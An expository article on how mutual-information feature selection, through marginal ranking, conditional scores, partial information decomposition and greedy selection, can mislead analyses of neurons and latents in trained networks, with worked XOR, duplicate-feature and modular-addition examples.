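# When information-theoretic feature selection misleads the analysis of learned systems

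## Mutual information, feature selection and what an analyst wants to know

Feature selection means choosing, from a large set of measured variables called features, a small subset that still predicts a quantity of interest, called the target. A hospital that records four hundred measurements per patient might look for the ten that best predict a diagnosis. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (Vergara and Estévez, 2015) traces the information-theoretic version of the problem to Roberto Battiti, who posed it as choosing the k most relevant variables from a set of m.

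Researchers now apply the same tools to learned systems, meaning brains and trained neural networks. The candidate features are then parts of the system itself. To find out how a language model recognises French, for example, an analyst records the activity of the model's parts on many texts, computes how much information each part carries about whether the text is French, and selects the highest-ranked parts. The ranking alone does not show that the model relies on those parts, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

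### What there is to rank

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP is made up of neurons, each of which produces one number per token. Heads and neurons are both units, the general term for parts of the system under study that an analyst might score.

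A language model can have hundreds of thousands of components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) worked with models that have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 neurons, with 9,216 in each of its 26 layers.

Single neurons have a further drawback, which is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition: a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties have to share. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the sharing. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets it out, the autoencoder takes the vector x of a layer's activations and computes a much longer vector

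c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where M and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from c. Training favours solutions in which only a few entries of c are non-zero for any given token, in the hope that each entry, called a latent, will stand for one thing. This makes the list of candidates longer still. The autoencoders that *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses for Google's Gemma 3 models have roughly 16,000 or 262,000 latents each.

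A ranking compares only the candidates someone chose to include, and it is not obvious that any of these lists is the right one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that researchers first hoped neurons and heads would serve as the basic units, and finds that latents in a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of latents resembling those of a smaller one.

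An analyst can't study all 9,216 neurons in a layer one by one, or test every subset, since there are about 10³³ ways to choose just ten of them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, note that finding the most predictive subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They describe the usual workaround, in which the analyst scores each neuron separately, keeps the k highest-scoring neurons and trains a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as whether the current token belongs to a French sentence, from a model's internal activations.

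Vergara and Estévez call this kind of ranking a filter method because the score does not depend on the predictor used later. Wrapper methods train a predictor on each candidate subset and compare the results, which soon takes a lot of computation.

### Entropy and mutual information

Several scores are in use. One is the difference between a neuron's average activity when the label is present and its average when the label is absent. Another is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. To make that exact one first needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy:

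H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values y of the variable Y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a variable with four equally likely values has 2. Roughly, entropy counts the yes/no questions that it takes on average to find out the value.

*A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) illustrates the next step with two linked coins that tend to land the same way. We can use the same numbers for a neuron that is either active or silent and a text that is either in French or not. Each entry gives the probability of one combination.

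| | French | Not French | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Neuron silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before anyone looks at the neuron, the language is a coin toss: H(Y) = 1 bit. If the neuron is active, the text is French with probability 0.8, and the uncertainty that remains is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits. By symmetry the same amount remains if the neuron is silent. This average remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy, H(Y | X), and mutual information is the difference:

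I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The mutual information here is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. That may look small for a neuron that lets an observer guess the language correctly four times in five, and it is a useful comparison when a paper reports a few hundredths of a bit.

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is symmetric, so the neuron carries as much information about the language as the language carries about the neuron. It also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a neuron whose activity never changes carries no information about anything.

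Mutual information is attractive as a score mostly because it detects dependence of any shape. Take a neuron with three equally common activity levels, 0, 1 and 2, and a label that is present at 0 and 2 and absent at 1. The neuron's average activity is 1 whether or not the label is present, so the difference between the averages and the correlation are both zero. Yet the activity completely determines the label, so the mutual information is 0.918 bits, the full entropy of the label. A linear probe on this neuron would also do badly, because no single threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2.

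The analyst also doesn't need to assume a model of how activity and label relate, as they would for a regression. Vergara and Estévez point out that smooth, invertible transformations of a feature leave the score unchanged, so it doesn't matter if one neuron's activity runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 500. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *MINT*, a software toolbox for neuroscientists, add that information sets an upper limit on how well any decoder could do.

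This generality limits what mutual information can reveal about a relationship. Timme and Lapish observe that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, one learns little more than that their activities are related; the value would be the same whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other. The formula also requires true probabilities, while an analyst has only a finite sample, and the usual practice of sorting continuous activity into bins requires further choices.

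### What one feature adds to another

Everything so far concerns one feature and one target. Conditional mutual information measures what a feature X adds about the target once another feature Z is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

It can be smaller than the plain score or larger, and the French neuron can show both.

Suppose the layer contains an exact copy of that neuron. Both neurons score 0.278 bits, but once one is known, the other adds nothing, so its conditional mutual information given the first is 0.

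Suppose instead that the neuron is active exactly when the text is French, except that a random disturbance flips it in a fifth of all texts. This produces the probabilities in the table. Let a second neuron be active exactly when the disturbance occurs. The disturbance is independent of the language, so the second neuron scores 0 bits, the same as a dead neuron. But anyone who sees both neurons knows when the first is wrong and can always name the language. Together they carry 1 bit about the language. Given the first neuron, the second adds the missing 0.722 bits. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) uses noise of this kind to show that synergy occurs in ordinary settings, although many filter methods assume that features do not interact.

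The vocabulary for such cases comes from *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010), which divides the information that two features carry about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Unique information is available from only one of the features, redundant information (redundancy) from either, and synergistic information (synergy) only from the two together. The paper's example of pure synergy is exclusive-or, where the target is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin tosses is 1. The two tosses together determine the target, although neither alone gives any information about it. The disturbance example becomes this one if the flips happen half the time.

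Write U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts, R for redundancy and S for synergy. The partial information decomposition (PID) for two features is then

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

I(X₁; Y) = U₁ + R

I(X₂; Y) = U₂ + R.

The left side of the top line treats the pair as a single variable whose values are the possible combinations of the two. A pair of on/off neurons has four.

A marginal score, the score for one feature alone, thus contains that feature's unique information and the redundancy, but not the synergy. The other feature's score also contains the full redundancy, so adding the scores counts it twice. Subtracting the bottom line from the top one gives I(X₁; Y | X₂) = U₁ + S. Conditional mutual information can therefore do better, because it excludes what the other feature already supplies and includes what the two supply jointly. However, it does not show how much of the result is unique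 information and how much is synergy.

An analyst can measure only three quantities, the two single scores and the joint information, and these are not enough by themselves to determine the four parts. Requiring that no part be negative sometimes gives a unique solution. For the neuron and its copy, the conditional information is 0, so U₁, U₂ and S must all be 0 and the whole 0.278 bits is redundancy. For the neuron and the disturbance, the second score is 0, so R and U₂ must be 0, which leaves 0.278 bits unique to the neuron and 0.722 bits of synergy.

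Usually it does not settle anything. Williams and Beer work through a case that one can restate as follows. A text is in English, French or German with equal probability; neuron A is active only for French and neuron B only for German. Each neuron scores 0.918 bits, and the two together identify the language, which is worth 1.585 bits. Putting these numbers into the equations gives

U₁ = U₂ = 0.918 − R and S = R − 0.252.

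Any redundancy from 0.252 to 0.918 bits is consistent with the data. At the low end there is no synergy, and at the high end neither neuron has unique information. The data determine synergy minus redundancy, here −0.252 bits, but calculating either amount separately requires an additional definition. For each possible value of the target, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two neurons give about that value, then average these minimums. Their rule yields a redundancy of 0.585 bits and leaves a third of a bit for the synergy and for each neuron's unique information. Other rules divide the same total differently, and Riedl and Rosas (2026) conclude in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that none of them is preferable for every purpose.

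### Three questions behind one ranking

If the calculations are correct and a neuron ranks first, what the analyst has learned still depends on the target. People tend to want one ranking to answer three different questions.

An analyst may want to know whether a unit carries information about a label they supply, such as "this text is in French" or "this answer is false". The score is then I(X; label), and how specific an answer it gives depends on the data. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for neurons that respond to politicians. If the comparison set consists of random tokens, hardly any of which concern other people, a neuron that responds to people in general will score about as well as one that responds only to politicians.

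An analyst may also want to know whether a unit carries information about the model's output, which is scored by I(X; output). The output differs from the correct answer whenever the model errs, so a neuron may track whether a statement is true even when the model's output contradicts it. Neuroscientists face the same problem when an animal sees one stimulus and reports another, and they measure information about the stimulus and information about the choice separately. Lorenz and colleagues include a further measure, intersection information, which is the part of the stimulus information in neural activity that also informs the choice. Like the other measures, it is calculated from observations of the system, without intervening on it.

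The question of reliance is whether the output would change if the unit changed, so it concerns cause and effect. The direct way to answer it is ablation, which means removing or overwriting the unit's activity, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Li and Subramani write the operation as do(S ← 0), where S is a set of units whose activity the experimenter holds at zero. The notation distinguishes forcing a neuron to be silent, which shows what the rest of the network does without it, from observing that it is silent. An observed silence gives information about the text, since silence is more common for some texts than for others.

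A high mutual information score is neither sufficient nor necessary for a network to rely on a neuron. If one neuron copies another and later layers read only the original, the copy still has exactly the same score as the original, for both the label and the output, but ablating the copy changes nothing. Conversely, a neuron with constant activity has zero entropy and so scores zero against every target, but later layers may depend on that constant, and removing it could wreck the output.

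The field already recognizes, at least in principle, that a network can contain information that its later computation doesn't use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers who study the internal mechanisms of neural networks, notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe in effect measures mutual information, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter causally. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between information that is present and information that is used, and adds that an ablation can establish that a component matters without revealing which operation it performs.

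*NeuroActiSep* (2026) ranks feed-forward neurons by how well they help to detect factual errors in a model's answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the top-ranked neurons beat the average for random neurons from the same layers, for every model and every number of neurons tried. The advantage shrinks as the number of neurons grows, which is consistent with a distributed code, where many neurons each carry a little of the information. The paper accordingly presents its selection as an efficient basis for a compact detector and does not claim that only the selected neurons carry the signal. This answers the question about the label, which may be enough for building a detector.

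### The steps of an analysis

Going from a list of candidates to a claim about reliance involves roughly the following steps, though few studies complete all of them. Choosing an estimator is fifth because it matters most once a score combines several variables, but even the simplest ranking depends on it.

1. Score each feature alone against the target and rank the features.
2. Build a set by greedy selection, adding at each step the single feature that helps most given those already in the set.
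3. If the data form a sequence, such as a text or a recording over time, decide how long a stretch to score as one piece.
4. Decide how many units to score jointly, from single neurons up to whole layers.
5. Choose an estimator, the procedure that turns a finite sample into a value in bits.
6. Where features interact, measure how much of their joint information is redundant and how much is synergistic.
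7. Intervene on the selected units, by ablation or by substituting other values, and measure what happens to the output.
8. If the behaviour matters for safety, check that the evidence supports the particular claim someone wants to make about it.

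## Scoring features one at a time

Marginal ranking, which sorts features by their individual scores, is the first step on that list, and many analyses stop there. Ranking n features takes n scores and a sort, so it stays practical for a model with 200,000 neurons. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity, scalability and good record in practice.

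Scoring features one at a time can still go badly wrong, however large the sample. The examples below specify every probability exactly, so more data would not change the rankings.

### Two features that score zero

Let A and B be fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let the target Y be A XOR B, the exclusive-or from the previous section. For example, suppose a model judges whether statements are true. A is 1 if the claim is true without any "not", B is 1 if the statement contains a "not", and Y is 1 if the statement is true as written. A third feature, C, is a noisy copy of Y that is right 75% of the time, with errors that don't depend on A or B. C might be a neuron that responds to phrasing more common in true statements.

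| A | B | Y | Probability | Chance that C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |

A and B each score 0, as any input of a fair-coin XOR does when scored alone. Knowing C leaves −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so C scores 1 − 0.811 = 0.189.

An analyst who may keep only one feature should keep C. If the analyst may keep two, the ranking selects C and either A or B, which are tied. That pair still carries only 0.189 bits and allows 75% accuracy, because either A or B without the other adds nothing. A and B together carry 1 bit and allow 100% accuracy. Guyon and Elisseeff raise a related worry about analysts who score features individually and discard the least promising ones before trying a method that considers combinations. Here that filter would discard A and B,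 so the later method could not select them.

XOR with fair coins is an extreme case. *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, by Kontoyiannis and Lucena, measures synergy as the joint information minus the two single scores. It shows that synergy can't exceed 1 bit for two equally informative binary observations of a binary target, and that XOR with fair coins is essentially the only way to reach that maximum. The exact zeros also need fair coins. But if A and B are each 1 in 60% of cases, they score 0.028 bits each while C scores 0.188, so the ranking is just as misleading.

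### A switch that is rarely on

Now suppose only one statement in ten contains a "not". A is still a fair coin, B is 1 with probability 0.1, and Y is still A XOR B. A alone predicts Y correctly 90% of the time, so A scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. B scores 0, because Y is a fair coin whether B is 0 or 1.

The arithmetic is the same as for the neuron and its disturbance in the previous section, except that B is now part of the task. When B is on, Y is always the opposite of the value A usually indicates. An analyst who keeps A and drops B gets 90% accuracy overall but 0% on the negated statements. Once A is known, B adds the remaining 0.469 bits of information about Y, nearly as much as A's own score.

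B's score is again zero because A is perfectly balanced, but it stays low when A is slightly unbalanced. If A is 1 in 60% of cases, B scores 0.011 bits and A scores 0.512. With A balanced, B scores somewhat higher, at 0.093 bits, if it forces Y to 1 instead of flipping it, but A then scores 0.758.

A rare feature can't have a high mutual information score, because its own entropy caps the score. For a feature that is on in one text out of a thousand, the cap is 0.0114 bits, even if the feature completely controls what happens in that one text. Sparse-autoencoder latents are inactive on most tokens, so ranking them by mutual information over a broad sample of text almost inevitably favours the common ones.

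### Trained networks that compute such functions

Ordinary training can produce a network that computes an XOR-like function. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known case from the early work on reverse-engineering transformers. In it, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons learned to add two numbers modulo 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon got the training pairs right while still failing on the others, and after around 10,000 passes through the training data its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

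Over all pairs, each input alone carries 0 bits about the answer, because for any fixed first number a, the sum modulo 113 takes each of its 113 values exactly once as the second number b runs from 0 to 112. Together, the two inputs determine the answer, so they carry log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits about it. The A and B example works the same way, with two possible values per input instead of 113.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network does it. Its embedding, the table that turns each input into a vector, represents a and b by sines and cosines at a few frequencies w. The attention and MLP layers then combine these using the identity

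cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks when c is the correct sum, and adds up the results for the different frequencies. The main network used five frequencies. Removing those five reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

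In this algorithm, anything the network computes from a alone, such as cos(wa), has 0 bits about the answer, because a itself has none. The value of cos(w(a + b)), if the network computed it exactly, would have 5.83 bits, because it narrows the sum down to at most two possibilities. A ranking would therefore put the result of the addition near the top and the terms used to compute it at the very bottom. So how well marginal ranking works on a network depends a good deal on where in the computation the analyst looks. After the network has combined A and B into one neuron, that neuron scores a full bit and is easy to find.

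According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers found that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. Each input still scores zero, because that score follows from the task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 converts the problem to addition by taking discrete logarithms. With zeros excluded, each factor again carries 0 bits about the product, and the two together carry 6.81 bits.

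Scoring pairs of features would not solve the problem in general. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) covers networks trained to add as many as five inputs, including a transformer that adds four numbers modulo 31. If the inputs are uniformly random, any one, two or three of the four numbers carry 0 bits of information about the sum, while all four together carry 4.95 bits.

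### Features that do not interact

All these failures involve features whose meaning depends on one another. But results from the 1960s and 1970s show that ranking can also fail when features are independent given the class, meaning that within each class the value of one feature gives no information about the value of another.

In this example, two classes, positive and negative, are equally common, and there are three on/off features. F1 is on for 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, F2 for 80% and 5%, and F3 for 71% and 1%. For each choice of features, the table gives the mutual information and the error rate of the best possible classifier.

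| Features | Error rate | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10.0% | 0.531 bits |
| F2 | 12.5% | 0.480 bits |
| F3 | 15.0% | 0.468 bits |
| F1 and F2 | 8.3% | 0.723 bits |
| F1 and F3 | 6.9% | 0.729 bits |
| F2 and F3 | 5.9% | 0.717 bits |

F1 is the best single feature on both measures and F3 is the worst. By error rate, however, the pairs rank in the opposite order to their individual features, with the two worst features forming the best pair and the two best forming the worst.

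The reason is the kind of mistake each feature makes. For every one of these pairs, the best rule is to guess "positive" if either feature is on. This rule misses a positive only if both features are off, so the miss rates multiply, while the false alarm rates roughly add. F2 and F3 miss 20% and 29% of positives on their own, but they both miss the same positive only 5.8% of the time, and they rarely raise false alarms. Any pair that includes F1 has a false alarm rate of at least 10%, because the other feature can't remove F1's false alarms.

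*Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition* (Toussaint, 1971) shows by counterexample that the best subset need not contain the best single feature. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) describes Toussaint's example as a full reversal of the kind in the table. It also credits Elashoff with an earlier, milder case, in which the best feature does better paired with the third-best than with the second-best.

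Cover considered an experimenter who can take two readings, either of different measurements or of the same one twice, with independent errors each time. He found a case in which measurement A is better than B if only one reading is allowed, but two readings of B are better than any pair that includes A. F1 and F3 behave this way. Two readings of F3 have an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 6.9% for one reading each of F1 and F3, and 10% for two readings of F1, which is no better than a single reading.

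Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, proved that any ordering of feature subsets by the error rate of the best possible classifier can occur, as long as adding a feature never raises that error rate. This holds even when the features follow a joint normal distribution. An analyst who knows only how good each feature is alone therefore can't deduce which larger set is best.

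### More information and more errors

The table also shows that the pair with the fewest errors, F2 and F3, carries the least information of the three. The mismatch is clearer in the repeated measurements. Two readings of F1 carry more information than two readings of F3 (0.742 bits versus 0.729), yet they produce almost twice as many errors.

Adding a second reading of F1 raises the mutual information from 0.531 to 0.742 bits but doesn't lower the expected error rate. The classifier is right 98.8% of the time when the two readings agree and 50% of the time when they disagree. The second reading therefore helps the analyst tell which guesses to trust. That increases the mutual information but not the accuracy, which depends only on whether the guesses are right.

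Several earlier papers had claimed that a feature set with more information always leads to fewer errors. Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2013) gave a counterexample in *Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information*. A doctor can run only one of two tests to sort patients into two equally common classes. The first test is moderately reliable whether the result is positive or negative. The second is positive for 37% of patients in one class and almost none in the other, so a positive result makes the class almost certain, but a negative one leaves a 38.5% chance of error. The second test carries more information than the first (0.217 bits against 0.167) but leads to more errors (31.4% against 26.5%).

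The usual argument for mutual information relies on two bounds. Write e for the error rate of the best classifier and h(e) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For two classes,

h(e) ≥ H(Y | X) and e ≤ H(Y | X) / 2.

The left-hand inequality, Fano's bound, sets a minimum for the error rate, and the right-hand one, due to Hellman and Raviv, sets a maximum. Both limits fall as information rises, but they leave a wide range between them. The error rate could be from 26% to 42% for the doctor's first test, and from about 23% to 39% for the second. Since these ranges overlap, either test could be the better one. A higher score guarantees fewer errors only if the ranges don't overlap. To be guaranteed to beat the first test, another test would need about 0.47 bits, nearly three times as much information as the first provides.

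In practice the harm seems to be small. Frénay and colleagues generated a million random pairs of features in each of six artificial settings, and the feature with more information had the higher error rate in 0.2% to 4.6% of pairs. In the worst setting, 95% of these mistakes reduced accuracy by less than 4.3 percentage points. On three real datasets, where they built feature sets one feature at a time, up to 7.8% of the choices were wrong, and 95% of the wrong choices reduced accuracy by less than 2 points. Most mistakes were between features with similar information and similar error rates. These figures concern choices where the candidates' information was known or well estimated, so they don't cover the XOR problem, where the ranking never measures the features' joint information.

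The error rate is not obviously the better measure for studying a learned system. If the question is whether a neuron carries information about French, a neuron that sometimes gives near-certainty is a real finding, even if it changes few guesses. When the goal is to build a detector that makes few wrong guesses, it makes sense to score the candidates by error rate directly.

### A ranking full of copies

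Marginal ranking can also fill a list with repetitions of one signal. If we add eight exact copies of C to the earlier candidates A, B and C, the top nine features are C and its copies, each with 0.189 bits. Together they still carry only 0.189 bits and allow 75% accuracy. The nine scores add up to 1.70 bits, more than the entropy of Y.

If we instead replace the copies with eight neurons that are each right 75% of the time but make their errors independently, every score is still 0.189 and the ranking stays the same. But a majority vote of all nine neurons is now right 95% of the time. Individual scores can't distinguish nine copies of one weak signal from nine weak signals that together nearly determine the answer. The second case is a distributed code, which also matters when choosing how many units to score together.

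Correlation between two features doesn't prove that one is redundant either. Guyon and Elisseeff consider two measurements that both centre on −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The measurements are correlated overall because both depend on the class, but their noise is independent. Averaging them therefore reduces the noise by a factor of √2 and cuts the error rate from 15.9% to 7.9%. Guyon and Elisseeff conclude that only perfectly correlated features are truly redundant.

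Correlated observations can even be more informative than independent ones. Kontoyiannis and Lucena imagine testing for a disease that has a 50% chance of being present in a population. If it is present, 2% of people have it. The test is wrong 10% of the time. Testing one person twice then gives more information about whether the disease is present than testing two people once each. With so few people infected, a single positive is probably a false alarm, so retesting the same person is more useful than testing someone else.

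Vergara and Estévez give an example that shows both faults of marginal ranking. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be fair coins, let x₄ be a copy of x₁, and let the target be 1 if x₁ is 1 or if exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. Then x₁ and x₄ score 0.311 bits each, while x₂ and x₃ score 0. The top two features, x₁ and its copy, allow 75% accuracy, the same as always guessing 1. Adding x₂ or x₃ as the third feature leaves the set's information about the target at 0.311 bits, because neither is informative without the other. The set x₁, x₂, x₃ carries all 0.811 bits of the target's entropy.

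Scoring each feature by what it adds once all the others are known can still miss informative features. Vergara and Estévez call a feature strongly relevant if this score is above zero. In their example, the criterion finds x₂ and x₃ but gives x₁ and x₄ a score of 0, because each makes the other unnecessary. Discarding both would lose information that no other feature supplies. Showing that a feature is irrelevant requires showing that it adds nothing to any subset of the others, and with 20 features there are 524,288 such subsets for each feature.

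### When single scores are good enough

A high score is sound evidence that a feature is informative by itself. If a neuron has 0.3 bits about whether a text is French, it carries that information whatever the other neurons do, and if the analyst wants only one neuron, the top-ranked one is by definition the most informative. Low scores need caution, since a feature with 0 bits may be useless or may be one of two features whose XOR gives the label.

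Ranking features individually finds the best set of k features when the two classes are equally common, the features are independent given the class, and each feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes. Each feature can then be scored by dividing the distance between its two class averages by its spread and squaring the result. The error rate of a set depends only on the sum of its features' scores, so the k best single features form the best set. F1, F2 and F3 don't meet these conditions, even though they are independent given the class, because their errors fall unevenly on the two classes.

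Ranking often does nearly as well when the conditions fail, particularly if the analyst keeps many features. *Selection Of Independent Binary Features Using Probabilities* (Kuncheva, Hoare and Cockcroft, 2005) studies feature selection for diagnosing diseases in cattle and sheep from signs that are present or absent. Its simulations used three classes and 20 features that were independent given the class. Keeping the two best single features gave an error rate of 22.7%, against 16.8% for the best pair. Keeping ten features gave 4.4% with single scores and 4.2% with the most accurate method tested. With ten classes, the corresponding error rates were 24.3% and 22.3%. A set of ten features out of twenty will usually include most of the useful ones, even if their order is wrong. Someone who keeps ten neurons out of 9,216 has less room for error, and these simulations excluded XORs and copies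 by design.

Scarce data is another reason to score features one at a time. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that ranking resists overfitting because it estimates only one score per feature, whereas a search through combinations can find pairs that look good by chance. They recommend computing a ranking in any case, as a baseline.

An analyst can also check whether a particular ranking has missed something by training one probe on the selected features and another on all the candidates. If the two are equally accurate, the selection has lost little that the probes can use. But the probes need to be able to represent interactions. In the first example, the selected feature C allows 75% accuracy and the best linear probe on A, B and C reaches only 81%, so the loss might look minor, but a probe that can compute XOR reaches 100% on the same three features.

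## Adding features one by one

Greedy selection is the usual remedy when a ranking is full of copies of the same feature. It scores each candidate given the features already chosen, so once one copy is chosen, the others add nothing. But it considers only one new feature at a time, so it can miss features that are useful only together.

### The procedure

S is the set of features chosen so far. The score of a candidate feature X is its conditional mutual information with the target Y given all of S, I(X; Y | S). The version that Wollstadt and colleagues recommend works as follows.

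1. Start with S empty, so the first scores are ordinary marginal scores.
2. Score every remaining candidate and find the highest score.
3. Shuffle the data to break any link between the candidates and the target, score all the candidates again, and record the highest score. Repeat this many times.
4. If the real top score beats at least 95% of the shuffled top scores, add that feature to S and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop adding.
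5. Find the feature in S that adds least given the others, and test it in a similar way. Remove it if it fails, and repeat until the weakest remaining feature passes.

The shuffled scores provide a rule for when to stop adding features. *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (Verleysen, Rossi and François, 2009) points out that the true information in a set can never fall when a feature is added, and that estimates from a finite sample are rarely exactly zero. Without a test, the procedure could keep adding useless features indefinitely. The best candidate's score has to be compared with the highest shuffled score, because the best of 10,000 useless candidates scores much higher than a typical one.

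The pruning step exists because features selected later can make an earlier one redundant. It removes features one at a time so that it doesn't discard both copies of a duplicated neuron.

Greedy selection takes much less computation than trying every subset. Choosing ten features from 16,384 sparse-autoencoder latents requires computing about 164,000 scores, or 33 million with 200 shuffles per step.

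### The earlier examples again

In the first example of the previous section, where Y is A XOR B and C is a noisy copy of Y, greedy selection picks C first because it provides 0.189 bits about Y. Given C, A and B each still add 0 bits, so the procedure stops without finding the pair that provides the full bit. If the analyst added B by hand, A would add the missing 0.811 bits at the next step, and pruning would then remove C.

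Greedy selection does better on the rare switch, where B is 1 in only a tenth of cases. It selects A first, for 0.531 bits, and then B, which adds the remaining 0.469. This works because A is informative alone, and once A is in the set, B's contribution can be detected.

In the first example, the procedure can succeed if A and B are even slightly imbalanced. If each is 1 in 60% of cases, the procedure still starts with C, but A then adds 0.021 bits. Once A is in, B adds 0.789 bits, and pruning removes C, leaving only the right pair. This works only if the sample is large enough for the 0.021-bit gain to pass the test. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of passing requires about 330 samples if A is the only candidate, and about 1,100 if there are 10,000 candidates.

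In Vergara and Estévez's example, x₄ is a copy of x₁, and x₂ and x₃ help only together. Greedy selection takes x₁ and correctly leaves out x₄, but then stops at 0.311 of the available 0.811 bits because neither x₂ nor x₃ helps on its own.

Macedo, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *Theoretical Foundations of Forward Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information*, conclude from cases like these that the analyst can permanently drop any candidate that S completely determines, such as a copy, because it can never become useful. A candidate that adds nothing at present but isn't determined by S should stay on the list, because a later addition may make it useful. They also explain that the procedure can't detect that it has stopped too early, because it would have to check whether all the remaining candidates together add anything, and greedy selection scores them only one at a time.

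### What the conditional score counts

Wollstadt and colleagues explain these results with the partial information decomposition, treating the whole set S as one variable and the candidate as the other. The conditional score is then the candidate's unique information plus its synergy with S. The marginal score can be higher only because it includes the candidate's redundancy with S. Redundancy is no reason to add a feature, so they prefer the conditional score whenever the analyst can estimate it reliably. However, the conditional score includes synergy only with features already in S. It includes none when S is empty, and in the first example neither A nor B is ever added to S.

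In one demonstration, the first feature is a noisy sensor reading, the second is a channel that records the noise, and the third is a poorer measurement of the same signal. The procedure selects the sensor reading first and the noise channel second, although the noise channel alone carries no information about the target. It then rejects the poorer measurement, which a marginal ranking would have put second.

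Their experiments mostly used 1,000 samples and 100 repetitions. In the nested-spheres experiment, the features are a point's three coordinates, and the target is whether the point lies on the inner or outer sphere. No coordinate had a significant score alone, but each became significant given one of the others and scored highest given both. A single coordinate does carry some information, since only the outer sphere reaches the most extreme values, but too little to detect in this experiment. Greedy selection starting from an empty set would therefore stop before choosing any features, and the paper lists this as a limitation of the method.

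They also ran the selection on three standard test formulas, the Friedman models, after adding irrelevant variables as decoys. The table gives the share of each formula's variables that the procedure found with the conditional score in step 2 and with the marginal score.

| Test formula | Conditional score | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman I | 100% | 81.0% |
| Friedman II | 50.5% | 56.8% |
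| Friedman III | 3.5% | 3.3% |

The conditional score clearly succeeded on Friedman I. One of the variables the marginal score often missed there has a U-shaped effect, and another has a weak linear effect. On Friedman II, the conditional score reliably found two of the four variables. Missing the other two did no harm, because they hardly affect the output and the chosen pair predicted the target better than any other subset.

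Friedman III is not a clean test, although nearly all of its measured information was synergistic, as in the XOR problem. The formula's output is an arctangent, which stays between about −1.57 and 1.57, so the added noise, with a standard deviation of 1, is large by comparison. The nearest-neighbour predictor also did badly with every possible subset of features, so a better search might not have helped much.

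A further test used time series designed to contain both redundancy and synergy. The conditional score found 99.6% of the true features and the marginal score 54.7%. Three of the features were each informative alone, although they affect the target only through their product and the designers had expected them to be undetectable individually. This is probably because a large value of one factor makes extreme values of the product more likely, and mutual information detects changes in spread as well as in average. Inputs that interact in a formula can therefore still be informative individually, unlike the inputs of a balanced XOR.

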